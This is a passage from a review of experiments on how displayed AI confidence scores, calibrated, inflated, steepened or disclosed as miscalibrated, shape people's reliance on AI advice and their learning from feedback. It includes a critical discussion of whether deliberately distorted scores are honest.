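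The first of these people then compares the AI with an inflated estimate of their own ability. When the AI displays a calibrated 75%, following it would raise their accuracy on such answers by 11 points. They would have followed it at their original confidence of 70%, but at 80% they keep their own answer. Drift also complicates the fix that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, which adjusts the AI's score to the user's stated confidence. If working with the AI changes how often users are right when they state 80% confidence, the system will need new records of its users as well as of its own answers.

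## Experiments that change the displayed score

People often misread confidence scores, so displaying a different number might lead to better decisions. Experiments on this seem to conflict, partly because they changed different properties of the score. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) changed its average level. Nizri and colleagues recalibrated two models and then changed the steepness of their scores, meaning how much the displayed number moves when the true chance moves. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) fitted both level and steepness to data. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) mainly compared scores with different resolution.

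| Study | Property altered | Task | People | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Level | Naming the city in a photograph | 126 | Switching to the AI's answer, accuracy, stated trust |
| Nizri and colleagues | Calibration, then steepness | Cancelling an outing, approving a loan | 150 and 175 | Correlation between forecast and action, stated trust |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Level and steepness | Paintings, cities, sarcasm, incomes | 200 in the US, 100 in the UK | Accuracy, confidence in the right answer |
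| Fregosi and colleagues | Mainly resolution | Logic puzzles | 184 | Accuracy, acceptance of good and bad advice |
| Li and Steyvers | Resolution | Finding the most common colour of dots | 110 | Accuracy |

### Level, steepness and resolution

Take the AI that is right on 90% of the strong half of its answers and 50% of the weak half, and start from a calibrated display. Tripling the odds at every score turns 90% (nine to one) into about 96% (27 to one) and 50% (one to one) into 75%. This raises the level. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 also turns 90% into 96%, but it leaves 50% where it was, so the display becomes steeper. With $c$ for the calibrated score and $c'$ for the one on display, both changes are cases of

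$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \beta + \alpha\,\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $\beta$ sets the level and $\alpha$ the steepness.

The steeper and raised displays show the same scores on the strong half but can lead to different decisions. A user who is right 65% of the time and takes the scores at face value gets 77.5% right with the steeper display, the same as with the calibrated one. The raised display shows 75% on the weak half, so this user follows every AI answer and gets 70% right.

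Neither change affects resolution, which a developer can't create by adjusting existing scores. An experimenter can give the AI's scores any level of resolution because they already know which answers are right, so resolution is easier to study in an experiment than to provide in a real system.

### Moving every score up or down

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues asked people to say whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got 65.1% right. Each participant chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the questions in every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Individual scores stayed within 15 points of the average. Participants answered ten practice questions, filled in a questionnaire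 about trust, and then answered 30 more questions, without ever learning which answers were right.

| Average confidence | Adoption | Disuse | Misuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 83.3% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 73.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 73.2% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

Adoption is the rate of switching to the AI's answer. Misuse is the rate of switching to a wrong AI answer, and disuse is the rate of not switching to a right one. Both miscalibrated groups gained significantly less from the AI than the 70% group (p = 0.018 for each).

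The 80% display raised adoption by almost 13 points but left disuse unchanged. This would make sense if adoption counts only the questions on which the participant and the AI disagreed, while disuse counts all 21 questions the AI got right, including those where the participant already agreed with it. Misuse would then count all nine the AI got wrong. On this reading, the average participant in the 70% group switched to about 5.7 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones, and the 80% display added about 1.2 switches to wrong answers and none to right ones.

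Someone who gets 65% of the photographs right would start out wrong on about seven of the AI's 21 right answers. The group shown 70% already accepted most of those corrections, so there were few good switches left to add. Participants shown 60% made about two fewer good switches and no fewer bad ones.

Most participants did not detect the problem. After the practice questions, the researchers asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of the 60% group and 26% of the 80% group chose correctly, less than the third expected from random guessing. Most people thought the confidence was about right. Trust in the AI's predictions averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale in all three groups, with no significant difference. An engineer who relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that the level of the score was harmless.

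The level of the score affected behaviour more in the photograph task than in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment. The speed-dating participants also knew something about the model's accuracy, whereas participants in the photograph task had only the score and their own opinions as evidence.

Li and colleagues call the 70% display well calibrated, but their design only matches average confidence to overall accuracy. If they had spread the scores evenly between 55% and 85% regardless of which answers were right, the ECE would be 0.075 and the resolution would be zero. The experiment is good evidence about the level of displayed confidence, but it doesn't show how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

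### Recalibration and a steeper display

Nizri and colleagues started from two real neural networks, one that forecast rain in Australia and one that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Recalibrating them with isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, and left accuracy at about 80% in both cases.

In the rain task, participants imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw the forecast, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan task, they read about the borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the forecast and could revise the rating. Everyone judged 20 cases and saw the real outcome after each. The researchers calculated the correlation between forecasts and ratings for each participant.

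Recalibration alone barely affected this correlation, which rose marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans. The next step was to deliberately miscalibrate the display, making it steeper to undo the flattening that the weighting function $w(p)$ describes. The exact inverse of the function displays a true 90% as about 97%, so that it carries a weight of 90%. It displays a true 70% as 82%, a true 30% as 26% and a true 10% as 5%.

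The steeper display, applied to the recalibrated model, produced a higher correlation than the recalibrated scores alone in both tasks (p < 0.05). It also beat the original scores and a control display that paired the same steep numbers with random outcomes. In the loan task, it was not significantly better than applying the correction directly to the original model. The random display got the lowest trust ratings, and ratings did not differ significantly among the other displays.

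The correction was also approximate, because the weighting function has no simple inverse. Nizri and colleagues report that their approximation is accurate to within one percentage point on average, but it is much less accurate for high probabilities. Their formula gives 99.8% for a true chance of 90% and exceeds 100% for true chances above about 91%, so some of the strongest forecasts presumably appeared as certainties.

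A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that participants made good decisions. The rain task has no right answer to compare their decisions with, because whether to cancel at a 30% chance of rain depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift. A participant who read every forecast as 20 points higher than it was could have the same correlation as one who read them all perfectly, yet cancel far more outings.

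In the loan task, participants could earn more money with ratings that correlated less with the forecast. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents otherwise, a rating of 4 won or lost 5 cents, and ratings of 1 and 2 worked the same way in reverse. Suppose five borrowers have repayment chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Rating them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives a perfect correlation of 1 and an expected bonus of 20 cents, while rating them 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 lowers the correlation to 0.95 but raises the expected bonus to 24 cents. Under these rules, participants maximize their expected bonus by choosing 5 whenever the chance is above 50% and 1 whenever it is below, so using 2 and 4 to follow the forecast more closely reduces it.

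Nizri and colleagues report that the 175 participants in the loan task earned an average bonus of 31 cents out of a possible two dollars, but they don't compare the displays by bonus or accuracy. Their result shows that a steeper display makes people's ratings follow the forecasts more closely, but not whether the participants approved better loans. The finding that recalibration changed little is also weaker than it sounds, since each display had only 30 or 35 viewers and the measure can't detect the kind of level error that halved the gain for Li and colleagues' participants.

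### Fitting the distortion to people

Vodrahalli and colleagues estimated from data how people use advice, instead of borrowing a curve from research on gambling. They collected 7,871 responses from 246 people on four tasks: matching paintings to art periods, recognising American cities, detecting sarcasm in online comments and guessing incomes from census data. Every question had two possible answers. Participants placed a pointer on a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw the advice as a mark on the same scale, and could then move the pointer. The "AI" was the average response of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, as participants read in the instructions, and its ECE was 0.074.

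People moved the pointer after only about half of the advice, so the researchers modelled the response with two small neural networks. One predicts whether a person will react at all, and the other predicts how far the pointer will move if they do. The researchers held both networks fixed and passed the advice through the formula for level and steepness given above. They searched for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both restricted to zero or more, that gave the lowest predicted cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The formula applies to the answer the AI recommends, so it never changes the recommendation.

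The search returned a large $\beta$, which raises even weak advice to fairly high confidence. With a $\beta$ of 1, for example, no advice is shown with less than 73% confidence. In simulations, the altered scores raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the advice had its original accuracy, 3.1 points when it was more accurate, and 0.7 points when it was less accurate.

The researchers then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly gave them the original or the altered scores. The altered scores raised accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all four tasks. The same formula, which was not refitted, raised final accuracy among British participants by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. For both countries together, the improvement in accuracy was significant (p = 0.009).

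Overstating the AI's confidence helped most on the tasks where the AI was much more accurate than the participants. The AI was right 90% of the time on paintings, compared with 64% for unaided people, and 87% of the time on cities, compared with 71%. Overstating its confidence helped less on sarcasm and incomes, where the AI led by only five to eight percentage points.

A follow-up with 100 people on the painting task suggests how the altered scores affected people. Two of the groups saw the same confidence score on every question, so the scores shown to them had no resolution.

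| Display | People | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Fitted overstatement | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Constant, high | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| Constant, moderate | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% |

The constant high display did about as well as the fitted one. After adjusting for people's initial answers, the estimated improvements were 29.1 and 28.5 points, compared with 19.0 for the original scores. With about 25 people in each group, these numbers are rough, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from persuading people to follow the AI more often and little from showing them when to follow it. Following the AI more often was the right choice on this task, since participants would have got 90% by copying every answer and no group reached that.

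The original scores may also have been too low for paintings. Averaged over questions, with wrong advice counted as negative, the advice was about equally strong on all four tasks, although its accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%. Calibrated advice would have been stronger where it was more accurate. The instructions also gave the AI's accuracy as about 80%, ten points below its accuracy on paintings. Part of the "overstatement" in the altered scores may therefore have corrected for these low figures.

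### Scores that separate right from wrong

Fregosi and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Their 184 participants each attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI labelled "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% of the puzzles right.

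The researchers counted a puzzle as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and the AI's confidence was moderate on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

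Calibration usually describes a group of answers, though, rather than a single one. If ten answers are marked 80%, perfect calibration requires two of them to be wrong, yet Fregosi and colleagues would count both mistakes as miscalibrated. Sorting puzzles by whether the label matched the outcome creates one set in which the label perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and another in which it does so in reverse. The comparison is therefore mainly between resolution in the right direction and resolution in the wrong one. Participants saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together from one AI, so they couldn't know when to reverse the label.

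Participants largely followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, which made a large difference almost inevitable. The odds ratio for rejecting correct advice, which compares keeping a wrong answer with switching to the AI's right one, was 0.54 for calibrated puzzles and 6.29 for miscalibrated ones. A similar ratio for giving up a right answer in favour of the AI's wrong one rose from 0.14 to 0.46. These figures show how strongly people respond to a verbal label and that they make more mistakes when the label is wrong, but they don't measure how much a developer would gain by lowering ECE.

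The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge, so difficulty or practice may explain some of the gap. Participants rated the advice on calibrated puzzles as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The researchers took this as a sign that people sensed the mismatch on the other puzzles, but participants may simply have recognised some correct solutions when they saw them.

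Li and Steyvers varied resolution more directly. They measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for a score unrelated to correctness and 1 for a score that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Participants watched dots of four colours for three seconds, named the most common colour, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 rounds.

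Four versions of the AI were right 66% of the time and differed in AUC. A fifth version was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants, but had an AUC of 0.99. Each version had 21 to 23 users.

| AI accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user, from the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
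| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

In the last two rows, lowering the AI's accuracy by 11 points did not make it less helpful to users, as long as its score still separated right answers from wrong ones. The less accurate AI also helped people significantly more than the more accurate AIs with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89.

The formula comes from a model in which the log-odds of the displayed score follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$ for right answers, mean $\mu_0$ for wrong answers, and standard deviation $\sigma$ for both. Resolution then depends on a single number, $d = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)/\sigma$. A user who is right with frequency $h$ on every question, and who knows what each score means, follows the AI above the score at which its chance of being right equals $h$. If the AI's overall accuracy is $\theta$, the user's final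 accuracy is

$$h\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1 - \Phi(r)\bigr],$$

$$r = \frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{h}{1-h} - \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right) - \frac{d}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The first term covers answers on which users keep their own choice, and the second covers those on which they rightly follow the AI. The last column of the table sets $h$ to 55%. Real users can exceed it slightly because they know that they are better on some questions than on others.

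Level and steepness don't appear in the formula. Adding a constant to every log-odds moves both means equally, and multiplying every log-odds by a constant scales the means and the standard deviation by the same factor, so neither change affects $d$. A user who knows the map loses nothing from either change. Participants in this experiment had 100 rounds of feedback to learn the map from, while Li and colleagues' participants had no feedback, which helps explain why a shift in level hurt the latter group so much.

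In the model, a user who knows nothing about the question should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters and resolution doesn't help. This limit is relevant to the painting task. The most striking results came from an unusually good score. Going from no resolution to an AUC of 0.76 raised final accuracy by only two points.

### When overstatement helps

Overstating confidence can change the outcome only when it leads the user to accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected. Accepting such an answer raises expected accuracy if the AI is more likely than the user to be right, and lowers it if the user is more likely to be right. Whether overstatement helps therefore depends on which answers lie just below the user's threshold for accepting them.

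Suppose a calibrated AI displays 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, and two users are each right 65% of the time on their own. One believes the scores as displayed. The other undervalues the AI and follows it only when it displays at least 75%. The developer then adds eight points to every score.

| Display | Accuracy of the face-value user | Accuracy of the cautious user |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 76.25% | 75% |
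| Eight points higher | 75% | 76.25% |

The cautious user now accepts the answers that are right 70% of the time, and benefits. The face-value user already accepted those and now also accepts the ones that are right 60% of the time, which is a mistake. A large enough increase in the displayed scores would lead the cautious user to make the same mistake.

Vodrahalli and colleagues derive a similar result for users who demand a margin of ten points before they follow the AI. The best display raises the AI's stated confidence just enough to make these users follow it, except where following it would make the final answer worse. In other situations, such as when users are underconfident in their own answers, the best display in the paper's model understates the AI's confidence.

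Many people do behave like the cautious user. The ChatBench participants gave too little weight to a language model's evidence. In Cohen and colleagues' study, people solving visual puzzles were far less accurate than their AI, even after seeing explanations of its answers. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), some participants kept their own wrong answers even when the AI was right and displayed high confidence. An overstated confidence score could counter this excess caution.

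Two experiments with city photographs provide the closest comparison between overstatement that helped and overstatement that did harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues used an AI that was right 87% of the time, far more often than the participants, and overstatement raised British participants' accuracy by 1.7 points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and participants 65%, and overstatement reduced the gain from advice by almost five points. People in the first experiment had been rejecting many of the AI's correct answers, but those in the second had been rejecting few, and nearly every extra answer they accepted was wrong. The experiments also differed in the number of options and in how far they raised the scores, so the AI's accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

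The AI's lead over the user doesn't fully explain the results within the earlier study either. British participants revised their answers more often on both tasks when they saw the altered scores. The increase was larger on the cities task, at 17 points compared with 10 on the other task, but accuracy improved much less. Some of these revisions may only have changed people's confidence in an answer they already had.

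Fregosi and colleagues present their result as a partial contrast with the earlier finding. The two results are compatible because the fitted transformation keeps the scores in their original order, while the miscalibrated puzzles reverse that order. Their evidence about confident mistakes is still a reason to be careful about overstating confidence, especially when the AI is often wrong. An AI that is right on half of the questions makes five times as many mistakes that overstatement could make persuasive as one that is right on 90%.

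The direction of the correction also depends on who is reading the score, so one formula can't suit everyone. The log-odds curve that Li and Steyvers estimated in their 2026 experiment describes people who, at the start, read a displayed 50% as 65%. If the true probability were 70%, the display would have to show about 59% for these people to read it correctly. Showing them the overstated scores would push their beliefs further from the truth.

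### The honesty of a distorted score

Vodrahalli and colleagues themselves raise the ethical objection that their altered AI can mislead users, and they write that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They also suggest viewing the altered number as a nudge that helps people understand what a probability means. There is a reasonable argument for this view. If a reader treats 97% as most people ought to treat 90%, then showing 97% when the true probability is 90% gives that reader a more accurate belief than showing 90% would.

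A score that the developer adjusted for the average reader also reaches people who take it at face value. They end up with a false belief and can't discover the error from the display. The score may also go into a patient's record, or into an automatic rule that requires 95% confidence to approve a case, where a true 90% displayed as 97% would pass.

Users may also adapt to altered scores. Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment received no feedback on individual questions, and the researchers list their assumption that users don't change as a limitation. At work, people often find out whether the advice was right, and experiments such as Li and Steyvers' ask participants to learn what a distorted score means. A user who has learned that "97" means 90% will treat it as they would have treated an unaltered 90%. If that user still undervalues the AI, the developer would have to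 inflate the scores again. Repeated inflation eventually destroys information. For example, tripling the odds four times turns both 80% and 90% into numbers that round to 100%.

A developer's interests may also differ from the user's. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, analyse a designer who wants to influence someone's decision but is allowed only a small calibration error. When the designer's payoff doesn't depend on the outcome and the limit applies to the ordinary ECE, the best strategy is to overstate high chances, understate low ones and leave the middle calibrated. The correction for $w(p)$ has a similar shape, although its purpose is to help the reader. An auditor who sees only the scores and outcomes would have trouble telling the two apart, and a low ECE doesn't rule out manipulation.

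Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should require confidence scores to match accuracy strictly or allow well-meant adjustments, and they call for an industry standard. They are particularly concerned about high-stakes decisions and vested interests. Fregosi and colleagues add that in medicine, a misleading score could shift responsibility away from the doctor who should be making the decision.

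Li and colleagues count Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's human-aligned calibration among these adjustments, but its multicalibrated form doesn't require displaying a false number. If a system displays 75% to travellers at crowded gates, that score is accurate for those travellers, and someone who learns how the system works has no reason to feel deceived. A developer who thinks people follow the AI too rarely could also display the calibrated 90% and separately recommend accepting the answer, instead of inflating the score. An open recommendation might achieve much of the same effect on the painting task, where a constant high confidence worked about as well as the fitted scores, but none of these experiments tested one.

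## What users learn from practice, feedback and disclosure

A fixed correction to a displayed score relies on people continuing to interpret the score in the same way, but their interpretation can change once they find out whether the AI was right. If people always learned what a system's scores mean, miscalibration would matter only for new users. Practice teaches people a lot under favourable conditions, but those conditions are hard to find outside a laboratory. A few confident mistakes or a well-meant warning can also lead people to underestimate the AI.

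### Learning what a distorted score means

Li and Steyvers (2026) used a moving-dots task to test whether people can mentally correct a miscalibrated confidence score. In each of 50 rounds, the 200 participants judged whether the AI's answer was right and then immediately learned whether it was. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who always gave the same verdict would have scored about 50%.

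Each participant saw one of four displays. In each display, the log-odds of the confidence followed one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. The two curves had means two units apart, and each had a standard deviation of 0.5. All four displays therefore separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, and someone who knew the curves could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The ECE values in the table are calculated from the curves and ignore the rounding of scores to the nearest 10%.

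| Display | Typical score when right / wrong | ECE | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 0.26 | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 0.29 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 0.29 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 0.70 | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident display accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first. By the last ten rounds, they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. People who saw the reversed display started out worse than chance because they assumed high confidence meant an answer was likely to be right.

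Even the "standard" display is far from calibrated. If $x$ is the log-odds of the displayed confidence, the two bell curves, with means of 1 and −1, give

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 8x.$$

The true log-odds are eight times the displayed ones. A displayed 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, but the true odds are $1.5^8$, or about 26 to 1, so the AI is right about 96% of the time. At a displayed 40%, it is right about 4% of the time. The experiment compares four distorted scores that carry the same information. No group saw a calibrated score, so the experiment can't show whether people learn faster from one.

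To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers let the intercept $b$ and slope $s$ of the log-odds curve change after every round. Let $g$ be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let $v$ be the user's perceived correctness beforehand. Then

$$b \leftarrow b + \eta_b\,(g - v), \qquad s \leftarrow s + \eta_s\,(g - v)\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $\eta_b$ and $\eta_s$ are learning rates. Psychologists call this a Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which the size of the surprise determines the size of the change.

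Suppose a user at the average starting point reads a displayed 90% as about 89%, and the AI is wrong. With both learning rates at 0.2, the intercept drops from 0.60 to 0.42 and the slope from 0.69 to 0.30, so the user reads the next 90% as 75%. A mistake at a displayed 50% would lower the intercept but not the slope, because the log-odds of 50% are 0.

Li and Steyvers estimated separate learning rates for rounds the AI got right and rounds it got wrong. With the overconfident display, the intercept changed faster after wrong answers (0.46 against 0.29), and with the underconfident display it changed faster after right ones (0.51 against 0.14). They conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the score.

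By round 50, the average slope of the learned curves had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 for every display except the reversed one. At the average values, the curve crosses 50% at a displayed confidence of 66% for the overconfident AI, 48% for the standard one and 29% for the underconfident one, compared with ideal cut-offs of 73%, 50% and 27%. The average starting curve crosses at about 30%, so people who saw the underconfident display already had nearly the right cut-off and mostly had to learn to apply it more sharply. People who saw the overconfident display had to raise theirs by more than 40 points and got most of the way.

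The reversed display was much harder to learn, although a reversed score is as useful as the original to anyone who knows about the reversal. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. After 50 rounds, 44% of the people who saw the reversed display were non-learners, compared with less than 15% for each of the other displays. These non-learners had an average slope of 0.01, so by the end they were ignoring the score rather than still trusting it in the usual direction, while the learners reached a slope of −2.15.

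The non-learners are also a reason to be careful with average learning curves. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) analyses 7,200 judgments by 240 people working with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. It points out that an average change in belief combines how often people change their beliefs and by how much. If half of a group shifts by ten points after a mistake and the other half doesn't move, the average is the same as if everyone had shifted by five. A designer would need different remedies for the two groups, since people who never update may first need to notice the feedback.

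### Why the lesson was easy

The experiment gives direct evidence that people can place their trust well even when a model is poorly calibrated. Users of the overconfident AI ended up judging its answers about as well as users of the standard one. In every group, the gap narrowed between how often people called the AI right and how often it was right. But several features of the task made learning to judge the AI unusually easy.

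The participants only had to find a cut-off, because at most displayed scores the AI was almost always right or almost always wrong. With real scores, accuracy is often somewhere in between. Suppose a user wants to know whether answers marked 80% are right 80% or 65% of the time. If the true rate is 65%, the user should expect 13 right answers out of 20. But a perfectly calibrated 80% score also produces 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, so 20 cases at that score aren't enough to distinguish the two rates reliably, and the user has other scores to learn as well.

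The participants also had no useful knowledge of their own. A user who does have such knowledge must learn how often the AI is right at each combination of its confidence and theirs, so the same number of cases gives them far fewer examples of each combination. Human-alignment may help. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment between the two confidences makes it possible to learn the best policy more efficiently. This supports Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's expectation that players of their card game would have improved with practice, though the theorem doesn't show that people actually learn that way.

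Participants received feedback immediately after every round, whatever they had decided. Li and Steyvers say that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder. Learning can also become lopsided when feedback depends on the decision. A lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid. Bad loans will eventually reveal that a lender trusts an overconfident AI too much, but a lender who wrongly rejects an underconfident AI's recommendations to lend sees no outcomes that could correct the mistake.

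### After a confident mistake

Li and Steyvers' participants used the same kind of AI throughout. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when an AI behaves badly for a short time and then recovers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. For each one, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions had made-up premises, so participants could not already know the answers or look them up.

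For a control group, the AI behaved normally throughout and was right 70% of the time. For a second group, it got questions 11 to 15 wrong while displaying confidence between 70% and 100%. For a third group, it got those five questions right while displaying confidence between 10% and 40%.

Afterwards, the group that saw the confident mistakes bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group (p < 0.0001), and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% (p = 0.03). The unconfident right answers lowered bets less, but the two kinds of miscalibration reduced earnings by almost the same amount. The control group gained 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for the group that saw the unconfident right answers and 4.0 for the group that saw the confident mistakes.

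Further groups saw different numbers of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Later gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
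| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

A single mistake had no statistically clear effect on bets. After five mistakes, people eventually relearned, for the most part, how to read the score and judged the answers nearly as well as the control group, but they remained less confident in their judgments and bet about a fifth less. Participants bet on their own verdicts, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could also bet 10 cents. The bets therefore measure both how predictable people found the AI and how much they trusted its answers.

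This reaction was more reasonable than it looks. Although Dhuliawala and colleagues call the AI's normal behaviour calibrated, its right answers always had a confidence between 45% and 85% and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%. In normal operation, an answer above 55% was therefore never wrong, and the five confident mistakes were the first exceptions. In the first ten questions, a participant would have seen two or three answers above 70%, all of them correct. A participant who kept count would have found that only about one in three such answers had been correct by the time the mistakes ended, and three in four by the end of the experiment, even though every such answer in the last 45 questions was correct. Trust would therefore recover slowly even among people who counted carefully, if they had no reason to think the AI had changed.

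The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the AI made its confident mistakes only on mathematics questions or only on trivia, people later bet less on both kinds, by an estimated 0.94 cents on the affected kind and 0.53 cents on the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which one system's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

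In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback on outcomes generally raised trust and performance over time. But when people relied on the AI and would have done better alone, their trust dropped and their error increased on the next case.

These results weaken the case for overstating an AI's confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated scores improved decisions, but their participants never learned which answers were right. With feedback, users would see that the AI had been confident in answers that were wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results because the earlier experiment did not study effects over time. Inflated scores could raise accuracy in the first week and lower it later, but neither experiment had people use them for long enough to test this.

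### Telling users that the score is off

A developer who knows that a score is miscalibrated could tell users instead of leaving them to find out. Li and colleagues tried this in the second experiment of their 2024 study, with 126 new participants and the same task of naming the city in a photograph. The AI was again right 70% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%.

This experiment differed from the first only in the ten practice questions. Before answering them, participants read that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation of the term. After each question they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. The 30 main questions had no feedback. In the table, "support" means the statement about the AI and the feedback together, and the figures without support come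 from the first experiment.

| | Overconfident AI, without / with support | Underconfident AI, without / with support |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the miscalibration | 26% / 74% | 29% / 76% |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | 5.2 / 4.4 | 5.0 / 4.4 |
| Adoption | 70% / 46% | 40% / 45% |
| Misuse | 41% / 32% | 30% / 32% |
| Disuse | 73% / 80% | 83% / 80% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.2 / 8.0 points | 6.5 / 7.0 points |

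With support, about three quarters of the participants now recognised the problem, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less, even though these were exactly as accurate as before. People warned about the overconfident AI followed less of both its bad and its good advice, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The warning about the underconfident AI should have encouraged people to follow its advice more, but none of the changes in behaviour was statistically significant. Both groups still gained less than the group with the well-calibrated AI, whose gain was 12.5 points.

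Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80% would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people achieve alone, and would have been right to reject more of its advice. This can't explain the result in the underconfidence group, whose example should have led them to read a displayed 60% as 80%.

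The cause is somewhat uncertain because participants got the statement and the feedback together, so either could have lowered their trust, and because the comparison is between two separately recruited experiments. Feedback doesn't seem to lower trust by itself, since the well-calibrated group received it too and its trust barely changed. The result is best read as a warning about telling people the direction of an error without its size. To correct a score, people need to know how often the system is right when it displays that score, such as "when this system displays 80%, it is right 70% of the time". None of the participants received this information for the AI they were using.

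Disclosure doesn't always lower trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions after one of five introductions. One introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. People who saw it rated their trust in the individual assessments about six points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw no example assessments. Their trust didn't clearly differ from that of people who saw one good and one bad example without the warning, so the extra information may have reassured them more than the warning worried them.

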